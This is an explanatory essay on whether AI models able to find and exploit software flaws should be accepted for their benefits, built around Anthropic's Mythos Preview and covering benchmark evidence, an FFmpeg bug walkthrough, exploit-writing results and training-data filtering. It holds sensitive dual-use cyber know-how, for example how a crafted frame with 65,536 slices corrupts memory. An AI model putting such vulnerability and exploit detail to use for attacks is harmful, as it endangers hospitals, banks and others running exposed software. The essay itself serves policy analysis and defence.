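# Should society accept AI models that can carry out cyberattacks for the sake of their benefits?

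## The question and the two positions

The most capable AI models of 2026 can find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. People also use these models for ordinary programming, mathematics and, increasingly, biology and medicine. A public dispute over whether society should accept the models' hacking ability for the sake of their other uses began on April 7, 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public.

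Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company did not release Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic feared severe consequences if that ability reached people who would misuse it. The company instead gave access to about fifty organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software first. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* names only one earlier case of a major developer judging a model too dangerous for the public, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, when the worry was machine-written text such as fake news rather than harm to software.

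"Held back" slightly overstates what happened. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to release this version widely. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June.

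### The basic terms

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that is trained on broad data and handles many kinds of task, such as coding, biology and law. Mythos Preview is one. A *specialised model* does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Suppose a clinic's website shows patients their appointments, and the web address of one patient's page ends in 1041. The patient types 1042 by mistake and sees a stranger's appointment, because the programmer forgot to make the site check who is asking. The missing check is the vulnerability, and it may exist for years without hurting anyone. Then somebody writes a short program that tries every number up to 50,000 and saves each page. That program is an *exploit*, a working program or method that uses a vulnerability to cause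 an effect, in this case the theft of all the clinic's appointment records. If neither the clinic nor its software supplier knows about the missing check, the vulnerability is also a *zero-day*, meaning one unknown to those who could fix it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that an attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit for it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis from spring 2026, puts the share of discovered vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited at 5 to 6 percent. Writing a good exploit has taken skilled people a lot of time, so the same analysis treats Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits by itself, perhaps within minutes or hours of finding a flaw, as a bigger change than its ability to find flaws. Together, the two abilities make up *offensive cyber capability*, the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use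 them to break in, steal or disrupt.

Dual use and joint production are also easy to confuse. Something is *dual use* if people can use it for both good and harm. Hacking skill is dual use. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) describes how attackers will use this skill to plant ransomware and steal data, while defenders such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, use it to find and fix flaws. *Joint production* means that making one thing also yields another, as raising sheep for wool also yields mutton. The claim that one training process produces both medical skill and hacking skill is a claim about joint production, and it could be false even if Schneier is right that hacking skill is dual use.

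### The objection

In its popular form the objection is that nobody asked for machines that can hack. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. A model with offensive cyber capability puts people at risk who neither built it nor use it.
2. Those people did not request the capability and had no say in whether it should exist.
3. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on others needs their agreement, or else a strong justification for going ahead without it.
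4. The developers have neither.

So the developers should not impose the risk until they get one or the other.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, made most of this case in April 2026. Its post *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet* points out that banks, hospitals and power grids run on the kind of software Mythos Preview had broken, and that the owners of many older or embedded systems may never repair them. The group also wrote that a private company had decided to build the system with "zero democratic input". One commenter on the post compared the company to a locksmith who makes a master key to every front door and then offers to change everybody's locks. In Scoop's *Putting The Calamity Makers In Charge*, published the same month, Binoy Kampmark similarly accused Anthropic of manufacturing both "the danger and the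 cure".

The point that nobody requested the capability gets its force from the claim that bystanders bear the risk. By itself the point is weak, since hardly anyone requested the smartphone either. But people who dislike smartphones can decline to buy one, whereas someone who has never used an AI model still has records at a hospital whose computers are as exposed as anyone's. *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026) cites general opinion polls that run against AI in the United States, but these are only loosely relevant to the complaint about bystanders.

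Experts disagree about how large the risk to those bystanders is. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that many professors in the field saw Mythos Preview as "pretty much more of the same", and expected the harm to fall far short of the worst cases. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. Neither denied that the risk exists. The objection applies even without a catastrophe, as long as the risk is serious enough that imposing it calls for an excuse.

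The argument depends most on the moral rule in its third step, which the critics mostly take for granted. PauseAI comes closest to stating it: "No amount of corporate responsibility replaces democratic oversight." Other critics question who gets to decide, without asking that the model never have existed. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, from April 2026, points out that no regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold the model and no government could have blocked its release. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* objects that the company turned to other powerful companies without including the people who weigh AI's risks in the public interest. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes even Anthropic's offer to bring policymakers together on the subject as democratically flawed. These critics might accept a law that gave the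 decision to a public body, even if that body then allowed the model. PauseAI would not, because it wants development of the next generation to stop until researchers can make such systems reliably safe and governments have rules in place.

### The reply

The reply also goes in steps:

1. The most capable general-purpose models bring large benefits, medical ones among them.
2. Those benefits come from general skill: reasoning, writing code and carrying long tasks through without supervision.
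3. General skill brings hacking skill with it.

So nobody can have the benefits without also having models that can hack.

People at Anthropic have made parts of this argument at different times. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the clearest statement about hacking skill in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published on the day of the announcement. They wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference on April 13 that the company had expected this before it built the model. He said that work on Mythos began when the company saw that existing models could be trained for cybersecurity work, and concluded that its next very large model would have such abilities "sort of inherent to it", without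 anyone having to draw them out (Washington Technology, *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says*, 2026).

Clark has also made the broader claim about benefits. In an interview published on March 27, eleven days before the announcement, Thompson asked why private firms should be free to build something their own executives compare to nuclear weapons. Clark compared AI to a single factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once, and gave biology as an example of an output that could be too risky to give to everyone but too valuable to do without. In *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast recorded on June 17, Clark said that the properties of AI systems that matter for national security are "intertwined with their economically valuable properties".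 Clark added that a company ordinarily builds jet engines and missiles in different places, and the government treats them differently, but AI brings the two together.

This account of where the skill came from is testimony from a company that sells the models. It deserves some weight because the company also holds the training records, but it falls short of supporting the reply in two places.

The phrase "come from" can mean that general skill is one way to get the benefits or that it is the only way. If specialised models could deliver the same drugs and diagnoses, a society could have most of the medical benefits without the hacking ability. Carlini and colleagues do not address this possibility. Their evidence links hacking to programming, since they say the improvements that make the model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. The factory comparison illustrates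 the further claim that medical benefits depend on the same improvements, but it does not prove it.

The phrase "brings hacking skill with it" leaves a similar gap. Anthropic's model learned to hack even though Anthropic did not set out to teach it, which shows what happens by default but not what would happen if a developer tried hard to keep the skill out. Clark does not claim that such an attempt must fail. Discussing nuclear weapons, he told Thompson that a company's job was to find the areas where deploying the technology is inappropriate and work with government to "take that capability surface off".

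If both gaps can be filled, the conclusion is only that society can't have the benefits without the hacking. Concluding that society should accept both requires another premise, that the benefits outweigh the harm, or are at least large enough to justify imposing the risk on people who did not agree to it. Someone who makes the reply can grant that the public bears the risk and was not asked. The objection allows for a strong justification in place of agreement, and the reply is an attempt to provide one. Clark even concedes part of the point about agreement, having told Thompson that society needs a much larger conversation about how to govern the technology.

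A separate argument, about timing, often appears alongside the reply. Graham told Axios that other companies would release models with similar powers within six to eighteen months. A commenter on PauseAI's post similarly defends Anthropic by arguing that competitors would have got there a few months later, so building the model first and giving it to defenders prevents damage. If this argument holds, it holds even for a model with no medical use. It is also an objection only to one company's refusal to build the model. It doesn't count against the halt PauseAI ask for, which would bind every developer and so stop the rivals too.

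### What "accept" can mean

People who argue about accepting such models may have quite different decisions in mind.

One question is whether to allow a developer to *train* the model. Once trained, the model sits on computers the developer controls, and the developer can use it, share it with a few partners or lock it away. The risk to outsiders is smaller at this stage but real. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. PauseAI opposes even training such a model, arguing that its mere existence makes a disaster possible.

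Another question is whether to let the *public use* the model. Users send requests over the internet while the model stays with the developer, who can put controls between them and the model. A *safety classifier* is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. With a *fallback*, the developer passes a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. *Vetted access* means giving approved people or organisations a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic expanded its vetted access programme for security professionals in October 2026, and the programme now has three tiers. Governments can also intervene in decisions about public use. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the White House in June imposed export controls covering all foreign nationals on Mythos and another Anthropic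 model, Fable, and Anthropic stopped offering both because compliance was too complex.

The last is whether to allow anyone to *publish the weights*. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*. The developer cannot recall those copies, and people who run their own copy can leave out the safety classifier.

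The head of computing at a small hospital may well want developers to train these models, because she hopes for new drugs and because her suppliers can use the models to fix the software she depends on. She may also want governments to forbid publication of the weights, because her hospital has scanners running on old systems for which no fixes exist, and a criminal with a downloaded copy would face no classifier or identity check. These views are consistent because the benefits she hopes for do not depend on public access to the weights, which would greatly increase the danger she fears.

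Clark's view is similar. On *Odd Lots*, he favoured a system that would keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from the general public while letting vetted customers, such as drug developers, use the most powerful biology models. But he also expects these capabilities to spread despite the restriction. Mythos "is not a special model", he said at the April conference: other companies would have equally capable models within a few months, and open-weight models from China would follow a year to a year and a half after that. If he is right, the hospital's head of computing can consistently oppose publication but will still have to prepare for it.

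## How one training process produces both medical and hacking skill

Anthropic's claim that hacking skill came out of general training makes more sense given what models practise. Developers train a general-purpose model in roughly three stages. The model first practises predicting text and code, then solving problems with checkable answers, then carrying out long tasks with tools. The stages overlap and companies publish few details, so outsiders know more about the general method than about how any particular model was trained.

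### What a model practises

Training starts with prediction. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and code, the model predicts each next word, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Knowledge improves these predictions. A model that has learned which enzyme cuts DNA at which point will be better at continuing a biology paper, and a model that keeps track of how many items a list holds will be better at continuing a computer program. Keeping track of list items helps the model write a script for a biologist that matches each tissue sample with the right patient. It also helps the model find flaws for a hacker, such as a program that tries to read a fifth item from a list of four.

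This kind of learning can carry over to a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how training to predict loosely selected web text once let general language models overtake specialised ones at many language tasks.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. The problems need answers that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for its model GPT-5.5, reasoning models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. These abilities are useful both to a doctor when a test result contradicts the obvious diagnosis and to a hacker when the obvious way into a system is blocked.

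Hacking probably suits this stage of training better than medicine does, because a computer can check the results quickly. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because a standard tool can tell real errors from imagined ones. They used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for bugs in Firefox, and all 112 that they sent to the browser's makers were real. Checking a proposed cancer drug takes laboratory work and then years of trials. A developer who trained a model on tasks that a computer can check might therefore get more hacking skill than medical skill for the same effort.

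In the last stage of training, the model works on a computer. It types a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times. It has to keep track of what it has tried and notice when an approach has failed. Anthropic gave an example from biology in June 2026, when it announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Over more than a week of largely unsupervised work, Mythos 5 assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a small model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. Anthropic also reports similar work in drug design.

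Breaking into a company's network also takes this sort of persistence. The intruder looks around, finds a password, tries it on another machine, and looks for a different one when that fails.

### Fixing a flaw and exploiting it

Someone who wants to repair a program and someone who wants to break into it both start by looking for flaws. Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to find a security vulnerability in a program, using an isolated computer that held the program and its source code. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. If the guess was wrong, it went back to the code. At the end it reported either no flaw or a flaw with steps for reproducing it.

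One of the flaws it found had sat for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that most large video services rely on. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 marks a block that hasn't been assigned to a slice yet. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But an attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices. The count starts at zero, so the last slice is number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats unassigned blocks as part of that slice. It then writes data outside the memory it should be using, and crashes.

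A programmer who understands this much can fix the flaw, for example by capping the number of slices. An attacker needs the same understanding, but a crash is of little use to a thief. To steal anything, the attacker must also turn the stray write into control of the machine, which Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard in this case.

For a while, the models could rarely take this extra step. In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. It had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the language behind interactive web pages, but it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The test used known flaws, all of which Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox 148,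 so it doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was at finding new ones.

Academic tests found a similar gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also ran code of its own choosing in 21 of the 41 cases, which no other model did in any case under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's makers checked the results and transcripts. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 repaired flaws from several kinds of software, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

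Fixing a software flaw and exploiting it share most of their steps, but a model can be good at the shared steps and still fail at the last one, writing the exploit. Defenders have some use for exploits too. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it can write an exploit to check that a suspected flaw is real.

Carlini and colleagues attribute these abilities to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy rather than to explicit training. This explanation fits the stages of training fairly well. Prediction and marked exercises build skill with code, reinforcement learning builds reasoning, and long tasks with tools build autonomy, the ability to keep going without a person's help. It also explains why the final gain in ability could come suddenly. An exploit may require a dozen steps in a row to succeed, so a model that gets somewhat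 more reliable at each step can go from almost never completing an exploit to completing one often. If each of twelve steps works 70 percent of the time, the whole chain works about once in 70 tries. At 95 percent per step, it works more than half the time.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking skill independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network for models to capture, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on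 average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no defenders monitoring it and the model started with access to it. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model took over the network in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also completed another simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

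AISI's results leave little doubt that the skill is real, but tests of a finished model don't show much about how it learned that skill.

### The viral-shell test

The Firefox and FFmpeg examples show a link between hacking and programming. Answering the public's objection also requires a link between hacking and medicine, and the best evidence for that link comes from gene therapy.

Doctors can use modified versions of small viruses, called adeno-associated viruses, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Researchers alter the virus to make it a better carrier, but an alteration is useless if it stops the virus's outer shell from assembling. Anthropic tested how well various AI models could predict the effect of particular genetic changes on assembly. The test used unpublished candidates developed by the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the models could not have memorised the results.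 Mythos-class models, the group that includes Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, outperformed protein language models, which are specialised for protein tasks. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task, and they relied on biological reasoning alone.

This is good evidence that general training can produce a useful medical skill that nobody aimed at, in the same family of models that learned to write exploits, but weaker evidence that medicine needs such models. Anthropic ran the test itself, and says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Beating specialised models at one simple task doesn't show that specialised models would do worse at harder ones, or that a better one can't be built.

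Medical skill, like hacking skill, can be used to do harm. Anthropic warns that the ability shown in the test could also help someone design a dangerous virus. At launch, Fable 5 therefore passed most requests about biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it did with requests about cybersecurity.

### The lattice results

In mathematics, one research effort helped both attack and defence. Much of the encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some systems use structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes the computations more efficient, while others use unstructured lattices without that pattern.

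In November 2026 Anthropic published results about both kinds. An internal Claude model had found these results, according to The Record's article "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say" (December 2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, explains what the results mean in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

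The attack applies to structured lattices and needs a quantum computer. With everything else fixed, the attacker's work grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component. Cryptographers had believed it grew much faster. If the work were exactly *n* to the power of log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would multiply it by about 130,000. If it grew as 2 to the power of *n*, the same doubling would multiply it by a 78-digit number.

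The attack does not threaten systems in use today. The full formula contains factors so large that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the current American standards. Those standards also keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding components. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who run these systems to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

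Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices are secure.

The attack and the reassurance are separate findings about different kinds of lattice, but both came from skill at attacking codes. Cryptographers gain confidence in a system largely by trying hard to break it and failing, and a weak mathematician's failure provides no such confidence. A model that could not attack encryption would therefore be of little use for checking it. In an earlier example, in July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses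 with Claude* (2026) notes that neither attack affected systems in use.

All this supports the link between attack and defence. It is relevant to medicine only indirectly, because mathematical reasoning may be one of the general skills that medicine and hacking both use.

### Measuring how far the skills rise together

Single cases can mislead, so researchers also compare many models on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A simple way to describe a model's score on one benchmark is:

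score = *a* + *b* × general ability + remainder

Here *a* is the benchmark's starting level, and *b* is the number of points a model gains for each unit of general ability. The remainder is the part of the score that general ability does not explain, such as the effect of luck or special training.

Suppose a hacking benchmark has *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.5, and a biology benchmark has *a* = 30 and *b* = 0.4. A model with a general ability of 100 should score 60 on hacking and 70 on biology. If its developer raises its general ability to 120, the scores should rise to 70 and 78. Now suppose another model scores 85 on hacking and 70 on biology. Its biology score suggests a general ability of 100, so its hacking score is 25 points higher than expected, and we might suspect that someone trained it specifically to hack.

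If joint production is strong, *b* should be well above zero for both hacking and biology, and the remainders should be small. Scores cannot go above 100 percent, so Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark instead of a straight line, but the idea is the same.

General ability explains much of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. Each benchmark's loading on that factor, which is roughly its correlation with general ability, was above 0.76. If the variation that the factor leaves unexplained is unrelated from one benchmark to another, the correlation between any two benchmarks should be at least about 0.58 (0.76 × 0.76). Epoch AI, using other benchmarks and a different method,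 found that the largest component explained only about half the variation. A set of advanced science questions and a programming test had the most weight in that component, in almost equal amounts.

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so this is only indirect evidence about hacking and biology. Comparing models released many years apart also inflates the figures, because a model from 2025 will do better than one from 2019 at almost anything, which makes unrelated skills look related.

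Direct evidence about hacking is more mixed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a February 2025 paper, tried several ways of predicting scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Some first estimated a model's general ability from its release date or the computing power used to train it, then predicted the hacking score from that estimate. These predictions make sense only if hacking skill follows general ability.

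*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found a looser relationship between models' general scores and their scores at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Several models with the highest general scores did not have the highest attack scores. Models that were good at planning in stages and evading defences posed the greatest risk, even when their knowledge or coding scores were not the best. This is evidence against using a general score to predict how dangerous a model is. Carlini and colleagues name autonomy as a cause alongside code and reasoning, and tests of knowledge may miss autonomy, so their explanation is easier to reconcile with these results.

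By AISI's estimates, AI models' hacking and ordinary software skills have grown at similar rates. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For ordinary software tasks, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from data published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the hacking trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. That lead could be specific to hacking, or the model could have been just as far ahead in everything else.

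### Why rising together is not enough

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, tasks that look unrelated depend on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves that ability gets a model that is better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, which developers do because customers want all the skills. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

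Whether society has to accept hacking skill to get medical skill depends on why models have both. If both come from the same general ability, a company that trains a model to be better at medicine also makes it better at hacking, whether it wants to or not. But if the hacking skill comes from separate training, the company could stop that training and keep the medical skill.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in the Claude models of 2024 and 2025. They were unusually good at long tasks with tools but worse at vision and advanced maths than their general level would suggest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and that had not made the models equally good at maths. The weakness in maths has since gone. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* gives scores of 42.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 97.6 percent for Mythos Preview on the problems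 from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. So the large improvement in maths came in the same model as the large improvement in exploit writing. One would expect this in the deep world, but also if Anthropic had simply put more effort into teaching maths.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models cannot have seen, and checking whether scores on it follow general ability. The viral-shell test nearly meets this description because its data were unpublished. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model when they don't know what it saw in training.

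Anthropic's account is hard to check for the same reason. The company says it did not *explicitly* train Mythos Preview to exploit software, but the training could still have included coding exercises that involved finding and repairing security flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that they regularly run their models against about a thousand open-source projects and grade the worst crash each model can cause. A company that measures a skill this closely could end up favouring it without special training, for instance by choosing the version of a model that scores best. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this, but an outsider would have trouble detecting it.

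Washington Technology reported Jack Clark's statement that Anthropic expected the skill in its next large model. The statement would be useful evidence here if Anthropic published a record of the prediction from before training, because a correct forecast is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

Developers can also train security skill directly. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model tuned for cybersecurity that competes with much larger ones on tests of security knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI has also tuned versions of its own models for security work, including GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview can still be true, because a skill that developers train deliberately in one model can arise by accident in another. But these examples show that developers' choices affect the remainder in the formula,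 and that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is right to caution that a single number cannot fully describe a model.

If developers can raise the remainder, they may also be able to lower it. Sheep give both wool and mutton, but farmers have bred some mainly for wool and others mainly for meat. Many critics of Mythos Preview might prefer the mix of skills in Opus 4.6, which was good at repairing software but had hardly any skill at exploiting it. But Opus 4.6 had that mix because it was a weaker model, and Anthropic's next model did not have it. To get the same mix in a stronger model, a developer would have to take deliberate steps, perhaps by filtering hacking material out of the training data.

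## Whether hacking skill can be left out of a model

The reply to the public's objection holds only if medical skill and hacking skill are hard to separate. A developer who wants to separate them can build specialised models that never learn to program, keep hacking material and hacking practice out of a general-purpose model's training, or train a general-purpose model normally and try to remove the hacking skill afterwards.

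### Specialised models

The best-known specialised model in medical research is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its folded shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

AlphaFold starts from the order of a protein's amino acids and looks up related proteins in other species. Suppose that whenever the 30th amino acid differs between species, the 85th differs too. Those two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed to match. AlphaFold combines many clues like this with patterns it learned from protein shapes that laboratories had already worked out. It then predicts the position of each atom and estimates how accurate the prediction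 is. A later version also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs.

Protein language models learn much as general language models do, with amino acids in place of words. The training program hides some of the amino acids in a protein, and the model predicts them from the rest. After training on millions of proteins, its predictions reflect which changes a protein can tolerate. If the model gives the usual amino acid at one position a 60 percent chance and a patient's mutated one a 0.1 percent chance, the mutation may be harmful and is worth investigating.

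Neither kind of model can hack. AlphaFold takes in molecules and outputs coordinates, so it can't read a program or issue a command. To turn it into a hacking tool, a criminal would have to train what amounts to a new model. People could still misuse these models within biology.

Specialised models do a narrower range of work than general-purpose ones. They can predict a protein's shape, judge a mutation, suggest a molecule that might bind or read medical scans. But somebody still has to choose which protein to target when the published studies disagree, notice that two batches of samples were swapped, and write the program that analyses the results. General-purpose models can do some of this. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, a customer working on genomics reports that the model picks suitable statistical tests and checks its results by independent methods. This is a testimonial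 on a sales page, but it describes work that AlphaFold cannot do. A general-purpose model can also build a specialised one, as Mythos 5 did in the animal-cell project when it designed and trained a small model of its own.

Scientists did this connecting work themselves before general-purpose models existed, and they could continue to do it or get help from a weaker general-purpose model. Opus 4.6 hardly ever managed to write a working exploit, but it can write a script that runs AlphaFold on a list of proteins. So some of the medical benefits don't require a model that can hack. Hacking skill may still be inseparable from whatever the strongest general-purpose models add to specialised systems, including the systems that already produce candidate drugs.

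### Keeping hacking material out of training

A developer who still wants a general-purpose model can filter its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes how this works for text that could help someone make a biological weapon. Documents containing terms from a list of suspicious words go to a small AI model, which selects the ones to remove. Running that small model took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the main model.

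Filtering is also fairly hard to undo. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe it as robust against attempts to restore the missing ability, although they expect partial recovery if someone retrains the model on enough of the missing material. Their experiments show that filtering depends heavily on finding that material. They trained models with 800 million parameters and tried to leave out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When only half of the training text carried subject labels, the filtered models learned the unwanted subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training.

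Filtering works best on facts that a model can't deduce from other facts. Suppose a virus grows only at a certain temperature in a certain broth. If the filter removes every document that gives these conditions, the model can't deduce them, and an attacker would have to find them by experiment.

Hacking is different because most of what an attacker needs is in the program under attack. A model that had never read an exploit could still find the FFmpeg flaw by following how the program numbers its slices. That requires understanding code and reasoning carefully, abilities no developer wants to filter out. Ordinary programming lessons also reveal possible attacks. A programmer who learns from a tutorial to check who is asking before showing a patient's appointment also learns to try requesting other patients' appointments on a website that lacks the check.

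Some experiments support this contrast between biology and hacking. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tested a method that puts a marker in front of dangerous sentences during training, on a model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers identified practical hacking text with a list of terms that included the names of basic processor instructions, which appear in any textbook on low-level computing. They also had to add harmless security text to the training so that the model wouldn't refuse too much. They had not needed this step in biology, where harmless knowledge is easier to separate from the dangerous kind. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried moving dangerous knowledge into parts of a model that a developer can remove. One component of the method accounted for about 16 points on the biology test but only 2 to 9 on the hacking test. The difference may be partly because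 the models knew less about hacking to begin with.

### Beam

In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, a much larger open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company tried to keep hacking material out of the training data by excluding exploit collections, malware source code and practical descriptions of attack methods.

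Beam still has some hacking skill. The company tested it on 50 private challenges from Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking skill of AI models. Each challenge allowed the model up to 1,000 commands to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. No model in the comparison solved more than 6 of the 14 hard challenges, and Beam solved the second-highest number. It failed the single expert challenge. The two best models solved 31 of the 50. In Irregular's own evaluation, Beam completed 43 to 60 percent of individual tasks, depending on the category, but none of the long scenarios that require an attack from start to finish.

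None of these comparisons shows whether the filtering caused Beam's failures on the harder tasks, because Reflection AI compared Beam with other developers' models, which differ in size, data and training. To isolate the effect of filtering, the company would have to train a second Beam with the hacking material left in and change nothing else. Reflection AI also trained Beam to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, so some of the failures could be refusals.

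It is also unclear how thorough the filtering was. Reflection AI says it removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the text for the first stage of training, but it leaves filters for particular harms to the future. It may have excluded hacking material only from the later stages, in which case Beam may have been trained on a good deal of it.

Beam did worse than most of the other models on the easy challenges, where most solved all or nearly all, and better than most on the hard ones. This odd pattern is roughly what one would expect if filtering had removed the stock tricks and left the reasoning intact. With only 14 easy and 14 hard challenges, it could also be luck.

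Even perfect filtering would leave two gaps. First, a user can paste the missing material into a request or let the model look it up. Second, Beam's reinforcement learning included more than 100 million practice attempts, some of them at programming and using a computer terminal. This kind of practice builds the persistence that hacking needs, even in a model trained without the filtered material.

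### Leaving out the practice

Anthropic has tried to hold back hacking skill in some of its strongest models by changing their training. The first was Claude Opus 4.7, which came out shortly after the announcement of Mythos Preview. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. The Decoder reports that the model improved significantly on Opus 4.6 in reasoning about biological molecules, and that its score on a test of reading documents rose from 57.1 to 80.6 percent. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that its hacking skill stayed at about the level of Opus 4.6.

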